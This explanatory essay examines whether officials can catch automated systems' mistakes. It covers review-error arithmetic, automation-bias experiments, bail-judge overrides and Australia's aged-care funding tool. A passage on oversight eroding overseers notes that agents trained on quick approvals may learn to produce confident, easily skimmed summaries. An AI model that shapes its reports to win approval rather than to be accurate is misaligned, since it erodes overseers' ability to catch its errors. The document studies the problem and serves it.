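A second model may be a weak check on the first. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with one another on legal judgments much more than models did. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models graded legal reasoning consistently, but their grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus, between 0.16 and 0.33. If models tend to miss the same things, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. The agency should therefore have people investigate a random sample of cases from scratch.

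Central control also has a political risk. Between October 2024 and summer 2026, 279 US immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, and the government appointed many new ones. TRAC counts this as one factor in the rise in denials, which had begun under the previous administration. Changing a court by replacing its judges takes years and happens in public view. A minister who controlled the software could get a similar result in one evening by changing a threshold. Caputo's rule about updates would force the agency to make that change openly, if a court enforced the rule.

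### Discretion that the law requires

Some laws are meant to give officials discretion. An official who must consider exceptional hardship, for example, doesn't follow the law by giving everyone the usual answer. Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges who departed from the expected answer under South Dakota's standard were wrong, because the standard allows several factors to count. If some of those judges weren't wrong, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than in the headline figures.

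The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, when the cap was still law. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down as a violation of the right to a jury trial. The judges who avoided the cap had sensed a problem that a machine would have missed if it always applied the law as written.

Quiet disobedience is still not a good way to improve the law. The judges' written opinions mostly didn't mention the cap's effect on the plaintiff, so the losing side could not have challenged the real reason. The Kansas court changed the law for everyone by ruling openly. Agencies can make open changes like this possible by letting people decide hardship cases and publish their reasons. Where the law does fix the answer, as with Joan's income limit, letting an official ignore it would mostly help the claimants he liked.

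### Being heard by a person

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automation changes the decision itself by favouring facts that can be expressed as numbers. An algorithm can count a tenant's missed rent payments, but the form may have no field for why she missed them. People may also feel they are owed a hearing even if it makes no difference to the result, because a state that takes away someone's income should have to face that person.

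Huq answers that contact with officials isn't always dignified. Welfare claimants often feel stigma, and some might prefer to deal with a screen. The caseworker also spends only four minutes with Joan's file and never speaks to her, so it is hard to see this as a hearing. She would lose very little if he were removed from the first decision.

The case for a human decision-maker is much stronger once a claimant objects. She may need to explain why the tax record is wrong, and someone has to judge whether her last payslip is genuine. Software could do part of that work, but she would still need someone who has to listen to her and has the power to pay her. An agency that automates first decisions removes a human check, though a weak one, so it should spend part of what it saves on appeals to replace that check.

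## Can officials catch a system's mistakes?

People who want more training or better roles for officials assume that officials would catch many more mistakes if they had the knowledge or the power. Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms in the way the law expects, and supporters of automation think that reviewers add mistakes as well as removing them. The evidence comes from experiments and court records. It is easy to misread because reviewers can miss a system's mistakes or add their own, and many studies measure only one of these failures.

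### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, but they also spoil a share *f* of the results that were right. After review:

error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the number of errors that reviewers leave in place, and the second is the number of new errors they make. Suppose Joan's agency handles 10,000 cases, its system is wrong in 5% of them, and its caseworkers correct 40% of the errors.

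| | No review | Reviewers spoil 3% of right results | Reviewers spoil 1% of right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors that remain | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| New errors | 0 | 285 | 95 |
| Total | 500 | 585 | 395 |

Both groups of reviewers catch mistakes equally well, but one makes the agency's decisions worse and the other makes them better. Review reduces errors only if *f* is smaller than *d* × *e*/(1 − *e*), which is about 2.1% here. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate. If the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same caseworkers would do more harm than good if they changed more than 0.4% of its right results to wrong ones. If it were wrong in 20% of cases, the limit would be 10%. Review makes no difference when officials cannot change a result, like the Australian aged-care assessors, because *d* and *f* are both zero.

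An agency can make review more effective by sending reviewers the cases where errors are common. Suppose the system refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and 300 of those refusals are wrong. If caseworkers review only the refusals and reverse 40% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones, they fix 120 errors and make 51. Total errors fall from 500 to 431, whereas they rose to 585 when the same caseworkers reviewed every claim.

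Counting total errors also gives every error the same weight. Joan could lose her home after a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful grant costs the public money and may leave a claimant with a debt. If the caseworkers' 200 corrections all spared people like Joan a wrongful refusal, and their 285 new errors were all small overpayments, the agency might reasonably keep the review. The agency should therefore measure *d* and *f* separately for refusals and grants.

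### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's score

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information contradicts it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for it in three studies in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Dutch participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score out of ten that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

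| Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer when an algorithm gave the score | Dismissed the lowest scorer when consultants gave the score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants followed the written assessment, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal involving a discriminatory algorithm. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms showed no significant difference in trust between the two sources.

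The scandal may also have changed how civil servants treated minorities. In the second group of citizens, 12.3% dismissed the lowest scorer if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one, whether the score came from an algorithm or from people. Among the civil servants, the figures were 5.0% for a Moroccan surname and 8.3% for a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination, although some may have given the answer they thought would look good.

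These results count against the idea that officials automatically obey a computer. But the participants saw the contradicting evidence next to the score and had no other cases waiting. They had also read that the score was 95% accurate, so overriding it may sometimes have been the mistake. The studies show that officials are willing to override a score, but not whether they override the right ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that are usually right, as pilots did with automated navigation.

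### Mistakes that reviewers notice and mistakes they miss

To measure *d* and *f*, a researcher has to know which results are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) knew this because they wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves. They showed 2,784 American online workers tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked them to judge whether the figure was correct. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

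The workers caught some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in their instructions. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of the workers left it alone.

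By analogy, Joan's caseworker would probably notice that the system had used last year's wages, but he would be less likely to notice that it had misapplied a rule about maternity pay. He would not notice the problem with the laundry wages, because the figure on his screen matches the tax record.

The workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, whereas accepting every suggestion would have been right for 43%. Review helped, but mostly because the suggestions were so often wrong. When a system is right 95% of the time, reviewers see far more correct results that they might wrongly change.

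Beck and colleagues also required some of the workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer figures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this part of the result among its evidence of automation bias. But they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the other workers). The extra effort had reduced both *d* and *f*.

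This complicates the case against the Home Office's rule that officials must explain rejecting a system's recommendation but not accepting it. Suppose such a rule lowered *d* from 40% to 30% and *f* from 3% to 1% in Joan's agency. Total errors would fall from 585 to 445, and managers would call the rule a success. But reviewers would leave 350 of the system's errors uncorrected instead of 300, and Joan's refusal could be one of the extra 50.

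Among the workers who had filled in a survey a week earlier, those who disliked AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. The quality of the first three suggestions made no difference either, which suggests that the workers judged each figure afresh.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers, who may be unusually careless reviewers because they have no stake in the task.

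Experts can still miss a system's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to re-mark a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the 5 was always wrong. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, which made the right mark easy to work out. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI had.

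When work that deserved an 8 had been given a 5, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the AI label made no significant difference.

The AI label's effect is modest. It is more worrying that experts with the right answer practically in front of them still ended up, on average, almost half as far from it as the original mark had been. The label did matter when the original mark was unfairly harsh, which is the closest equivalent to a wrongful refusal. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, but they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks.

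### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers who often override a system can still pass on its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed this in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay money they had received. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these people as if they were applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

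About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both AI groups could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

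The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But recommendations that change only a few choices in a hundred can still shift who gets the jobs if they always favor the same kind of applicant.

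Thirteen of the professionals gave follow-up interviews about such choices. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission concludes in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own performance. A benefits agency could do the same. Joan's caseworker cannot see a bias in his own decisions if he looks at one claim at a time.

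### Judges who overrule risk scores

The best evidence from real public decisions comes from bail hearings in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges used their own discretion, overriding 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

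Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated it from the records of similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. They could do this because defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. They then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. If the shares differed, a judge could look more accurate simply by detaining more people.

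Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Random overrides add errors to any system that is right more often than wrong. A reviewer who changes results at random changes the same share of right results as wrong ones, so *d* equals *f* and the formula gives an error rate of e + f(1 − 2e), which is higher than *e* when *e* is below 0.5. If Joan's caseworkers reversed a random 10% of results, the agency's errors would rise from 500 to 1,400.

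The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They had similar experience and politics to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

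Banning overrides would lose the corrections an agency's best reviewers make, but encouraging everyone to override would lead to more random changes by the worst ones. The agency could instead measure how accurate each official's overrides are and have the best reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

This evidence comes from one algorithm in one city, and Green mentions staff in Allegheny County who overrode many of a model's errors. Bail decisions also require a prediction, whereas Joan's income is a fact that a caseworker can check. A caseworker who phones her gains information the system lacks, as the best judges did.

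Officials may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations to judges. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges get less blame for releasing someone dangerous if the algorithm recommended release. Teaching judges how the algorithm works would not remove that incentive.

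### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

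Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. At identifying birds, the people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

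The same pattern holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. AI agents selected and read the papers, and people checked little of their work, so individual figures may be off.

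Before adding a reviewer, an agency should find out whether the reviewer or the system does better alone. The answer depends on what information the reviewer can get. A caseworker who sees only the system's own figures will probably do worse than the system, but he may do better if he has ten minutes to gather information by telephone.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than the rest, although other features of those experiments might explain this. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used an online fact-checking experiment to work out which cases to automate and which to give to people. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment,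 and they made less effort when the AI's predictions had high confidence. This is a reason to have people check only a random sample of the cases in which the AI's confidence is highest.

### Explanations and training

None of these studies shows a remedy that helped public officials catch more of a system's mistakes. The Dutch scandal comes closest, as it seems to have made civil servants warier of an algorithm, but not necessarily more accurate. The evidence on remedies comes from studies of other professionals and volunteers.

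Explanations have a mixed record. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained itself. But that gain is relative to working alone, and people can achieve it by following a good system more closely, without catching more of its mistakes. All the hiring and lending professionals who had an AI saw explanations, and the discriminatory AI still influenced the people who used it. In a fair test, Joan's agency would attach explanations to both right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each the caseworkers changed.

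There is less evidence on training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions to some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the rest. The course may have helped somewhat, which the trial could not test because everyone had taken it, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. The Greek teachers who felt confident with technology were more inclined to let the AI's harsh marks stand, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

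More specific training might work better. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the researchers who tested the Greek teachers are developing a course that shows teachers how and when they are likely to misjudge. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that teaching the subject itself could also help. Their online workers did worst on errors that required them to apply the rules for counting emissions, so they lacked knowledge of the subject rather than of AI. A caseworker might likewise catch more mistakes after a week studying the benefit rules than after a week studying machine learning.

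### Deciding first, more time and planted errors

An official who decides before seeing the system's recommendation cannot be swayed by it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this order based on earlier research, but doesn't report a trial with officials.

The benefit of having both a caseworker and a system judge each claim depends on what the agency does when they disagree. Suppose the caseworker alone gets 90% of claims right, the system gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 1,400 of 10,000 claims. The system is right in 950 of those and the caseworker in 450, so the agency would make more errors if he always overrode the system. But it could telephone the claimant whenever they disagree. If it then settled 90% of the disagreements correctly, it would make 140 errors on those claims, plus 50 on claims where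 both had made the same mistake. The total would be 190 errors, compared with 500 if it relied on the system alone.

In practice, the caseworker and the system will often make related mistakes. If both rely on Joan's tax record, they will agree that she earns too much, and nobody will ring her. Having the official decide first works only if he has his own source of information.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time people spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy before adjusting for their other characteristics. After adjustment, slower workers caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. The workers chose their own pace, so this doesn't show what would happen if a manager gave everyone more time. But it suggests that officials who look at the same screen for longer may start to see problems that aren't there.

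Planted errors mainly measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. The agency adds invented claims containing known mistakes to the caseworker's queue and counts how many mistakes he catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a caseworker who misses some should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The agency should also plant correct claims that look odd, because a caseworker who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

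Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the scores to judge staff rather than support them. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted claims and check the real ones less carefully.

### How overseeing a system can erode skill

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while an official may oversee the same system for years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

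Officials who approve an agent's work can gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. They have fewer occasions to look for evidence themselves, so they lose practice, and new staff may never acquire the skill. Agents also produce long records of plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and people who face one request for approval after another stop paying close attention. The developer may then treat those quick approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent to produce more of whatever gets approved, which would favor confident summaries that are easy to skim.

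At Joan's agency, a loss of skill could cancel nearly all the benefit of review without anyone noticing. Suppose the careful caseworkers, who wrongly override only 1% of correct results, start by catching 40% of the system's errors but after some years catch only 20%. Total errors would rise from 395 to 495, almost the same as with no review. The override rate would also fall, which managers might take as evidence that the system has improved.

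Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, users' accounts and early laboratory results, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence follows benefits officials over several years. Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled results don't show what happens to people's skills in the long run. Sceptics expect people to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise.

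The argument is plausible enough to justify a small precaution. Mitchell and colleagues propose that staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. Joan's agency could give each caseworker a few claims a week with no recommendation attached. This would take a little extra time, but the agency would still have staff who can decide a claim when the system fails or when Joan appeals. It could also use those claims to check whether caseworkers' unaided decisions were getting worse.

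### A trial that would settle the question

A benefits agency could find out whether its reviewers mainly lack understanding or power by randomly dividing them into four groups. One group would carry on as before. Another would get training on the benefit rules and the system's typical mistakes. A third would get no training, but would have time to telephone claimants and the power to correct the income figure. The fourth would get the training, the time and the power.

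The agency would record the system's own result for every claim, so it would not need to leave a group of claims unreviewed. Investigators would then thoroughly check a random sample to establish the right decision on each claim, without knowing which group had handled it. They could calculate *d* and *f* for each group, separately for refusals and grants. The agency would pay anyone it had wrongly refused.

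The investigators would need to check about 2,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 585 and 395 errors per 10,000 cases. They would need more claims if caseworkers differ as much as the bail judges did. Each 2,000 claims would contain only about 100 of the system's errors, so planted errors would help show which kinds the caseworkers miss. The trial should last at least a year, and a small extra group should work without the system throughout to show whether the others lose skill.

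If training alone helped caseworkers catch a larger share of mistakes without leading them to overturn more correct results, lack of understanding would be the main problem in that agency. If caseworkers improved only when they could call claimants and correct the record, the agency should redesign the job first. If no group made fewer errors than the system alone, the agency would have good reason to move caseworkers from routine review to appeals.

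## Australian aged-care assessors who could not change the result

Joan's caseworker is invented, but since November 2025 aged-care assessors in Australia have had to accept results they think are wrong. They visit older people who want services at home, such as nursing, cleaning or help with showering, and record what they find in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The program calculates each person's funding from the national home-care scheme, Support at Home. Understanding and authority usually go together, but an assessor who concludes that the result is too low has no authority to replace it, however well she understands the person's needs.

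### How answers become a funding level

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm that sorts older people into funding levels. The assessor answers questions about the person and, where necessary, uses one or more of 11 established clinical tests, such as those for memory or mobility. The algorithm then sets the funding level, and a separate algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

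The funding algorithm has three layers, according to internal emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can do for herself, the second covers how far her current help meets her needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make her care more complicated than that of similar people. The third layer uses regression equations, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results.

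Here is an invented and much simpler version. Ruth is 84 and cannot shower, cook or walk outdoors alone.

| Layer | Invented rule | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 2 points each if she can't shower or cook alone, 1 if she can't walk outdoors alone | 5 |
| Current help | Subtract the points for anything that someone already does for her | Her daughter cooks, so 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Compounding factors | Add 1 if 0.5 × falls in the past year, plus 1 for memory problems, comes to at least 2 | One fall and memory problems make 1.5, so she stays on 3 |

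Ruth gets level 3. Her assessor has noticed that Ruth's daughter is exhausted and may soon stop coming, which would leave Ruth needing level 5. But the rules count the help Ruth has today, so the assessor can answer every question correctly and still get a result she considers wrong. The assessor might be tempted to record a second fall, which would lift Ruth to level 4. When assessors can't change the result, they may use their discretion in the answers instead, where it is much harder to see.

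### The end of the override

Support at Home began on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act also took effect. Assessors had previously been freer to override the tool, but a new edition of their manual allowed overrides only when they were recommending residential care or certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. For ongoing support at home, they had to accept the level the tool assigned. The email announcing the manual listed moving someone from level 3 to level 4 as an example of what they should not do.

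The department gave a legal explanation. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides each person's level, but the department read the criteria in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules as leaving no room for a different level. The delegate therefore makes the decision but has no discretion, much like the Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. The published rules also spelled out only the first two layers, not the equations in the third, so nobody could work out a person's level from the law alone.

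The override button stayed in the software. An assessor who used it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations that employ the assessors. Officials said the change clarified when overrides were possible. But in their notes for telephone calls to those organisations on the eve of the new Act, one question they prepared to answer began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Officials later told a Senate hearing that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, according to Aged Care Guide.

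### Limited money and consistent results

The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Health minister Mark Butler said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler doorstop, Canberra* (2026) that results had varied wildly before the tool was introduced and that a Royal Commission had recommended the new system. The commission, which reported on aged care in 2021, wanted a single assessment process to replace two existing programs.

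The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, 98,606 people were waiting for an assessment and another 100,191 were waiting for ongoing support at the level they had already been approved for. Suppose a fixed budget of $30 million pays for 1,000 people at an average of $30,000 each. If assessors raise the funding of 100 of them by $15,000 each, the extra $1.5 million would have paid for 50 others. Assessors see the people they assess but not the 50 who wait longer as a result, so they have little reason to be strict.

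This is a good argument for limiting overrides, but it doesn't justify a wrong classification. If the government cannot afford what people need, it can lower the amount attached to each level or lengthen the queue, and defend that choice in public. If the tool instead understates someone's needs, a shortage of money looks like a clinical finding about that person.

### What the trials tested

As evidence that the tool works, the department cites a live trial of about 22,000 assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. Yet Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at the Senate hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. These accounts could both be accurate, because the 2023 trial collected answers to the tool's questions, and the department then used those answers to build the algorithm. Building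 the algorithm from those cases doesn't show how well it classifies people outside the trial.

The released documents include a review of the trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The department had asked only whether the data were fit for building a classification system, so Taylor Fry did not review the modelling or assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision, and said it was prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding. It also urged the department not to rely solely on the firm's opinion.

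Some of the trial data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors hardly used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. People with dementia are therefore an obvious group to check, though this gap doesn't prove that the algorithm misjudges them.

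A broader criticism, in an Aged Care Insite article, is that each of the 11 clinical tests has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Errors can accumulate if one wrong result sends a person down the wrong branch of a decision tree, but if a formula averages several scores, unrelated errors partly cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the tool's results predict the services people go on to need.

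### Complaints and reviews

Ageing Australia, which represents aged-care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of people who had received an incorrect result, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The organisation gathered these cases itself, and providers earn more when their clients have more funding. The cases show what kinds of mistake people allege, but not how common mistakes are.

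People can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days of receiving notice of it. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 reviews:

| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed the result in 132 (59%) of the 224 cases in which they either affirmed or changed it. This high rate isn't the tool's error rate, because people ask for a review when they already suspect a mistake. It also doesn't distinguish faulty rules from wrongly recorded answers. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it binds delegates, reviewers can correct Ruth's answers but must then accept the level the same rules produce.

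The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some people may have obtained a new assessment and others may have given up or died. Only the older person or a registered supporter can ask for a review, which might explain some of the requests without legal standing. A daughter who asks for a review without registering could lose on that ground even if her mother's level is wrong.

### The Ombudsman's findings

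The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. Two commissioners at the Australian Human Rights Commission said in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* that human oversight, transparency and review are essential to protect older people.

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, because the law gave them no authority to substitute another. Public information also did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result.

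The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should be able to have them reviewed and get explanations in plain language, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them. The second was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

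The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. They were using the phrase in different senses: experts can read rules and regression equations, but this model was obscure because the department had not published all of it. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that it would let independent specialists recalculate people's results.

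The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it does not support the strongest accusation, that the government designed the tool to understate people's needs. The Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) says a television investigation revealed this. The Ombudsman did reject part of the department's defence, pointing out that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

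How much harm the tool has done is also unclear. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, says a Senate committee's interim report in November found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care. Yesil adds that older people were ending up in hospital before they received support. But the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and the structure of co-payments as things that can speed up people's decline. Someone who goes into hospital while waiting for an assessment has not yet had a result from the tool.

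### An override bill and a narrower route

The Senate voted in July 2026 to restore the override. The conservative Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor Party opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had understated a person's needs or priority. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. The bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In November, the Senate committee was still asking for a change in the law.

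The Ombudsman also recommended legislation, but under its test delegates could substitute a decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The bill would allow only upward corrections, so people would not have to fear losing funding by complaining, but overrides could only add to the total cost. A test of clinical appropriateness could in principle also lower someone's level, although few people would ask for that.

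The department noted the Ombudsman's recommendation without agreeing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

A route for exceptional cases controls costs better than a general override, but it may miss mistakes in ordinary cases. Ruth's situation is ordinary, since many older people depend on a tired relative. If the rules handle it badly, they will do so thousands of times, and each person will have to prove her case is unusual.

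The government could allow more overrides without returning to the old inconsistency. A delegate could record a short clinical reason for each override, and a second clinician could check a random sample. The department could compare rates between organisations and change the rule itself when delegates often recorded the same reason. The department should already have records of how often assessors overrode the tool before November 2025. Publishing those records, with the direction of each change, would show whether assessors had mostly been correcting the tool or being generous.

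### Lack of power or lack of knowledge

This case supports the view that the main problem is how roles are designed. An assessor could see that a result didn't suit the person she had just visited, but she had no authority to change it, and training would not have given her any. She had information that the tool lacked. Having such information also distinguished the few bail judges who improved on an algorithm's recommendations.

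But nobody has established how often the assessors were right. Most of those bail judges made things worse when they overrode the algorithm, though they too must have thought they had good reasons. The case shows that assessors lacked the power to correct mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they would have used that power well.

Understanding how the answers affected the result also mattered, because assessors still controlled those answers. If an assessor wrongly recorded that Ruth could shower alone, a delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. But someone had to notice the mistake first, which was difficult when neither Ruth nor her assessor could see how much the answer counted. Even with no override, a clear explanation could have led Ruth to the mistake and helped her write a useful request for review. It would have helped much less if the mistake was in the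 rule rather than the answers.

The department has attributed wrong results to the people using the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". It is fair to hold assessors responsible for the accuracy of their answers, but not for a level that results from accurate answers and that they cannot change.

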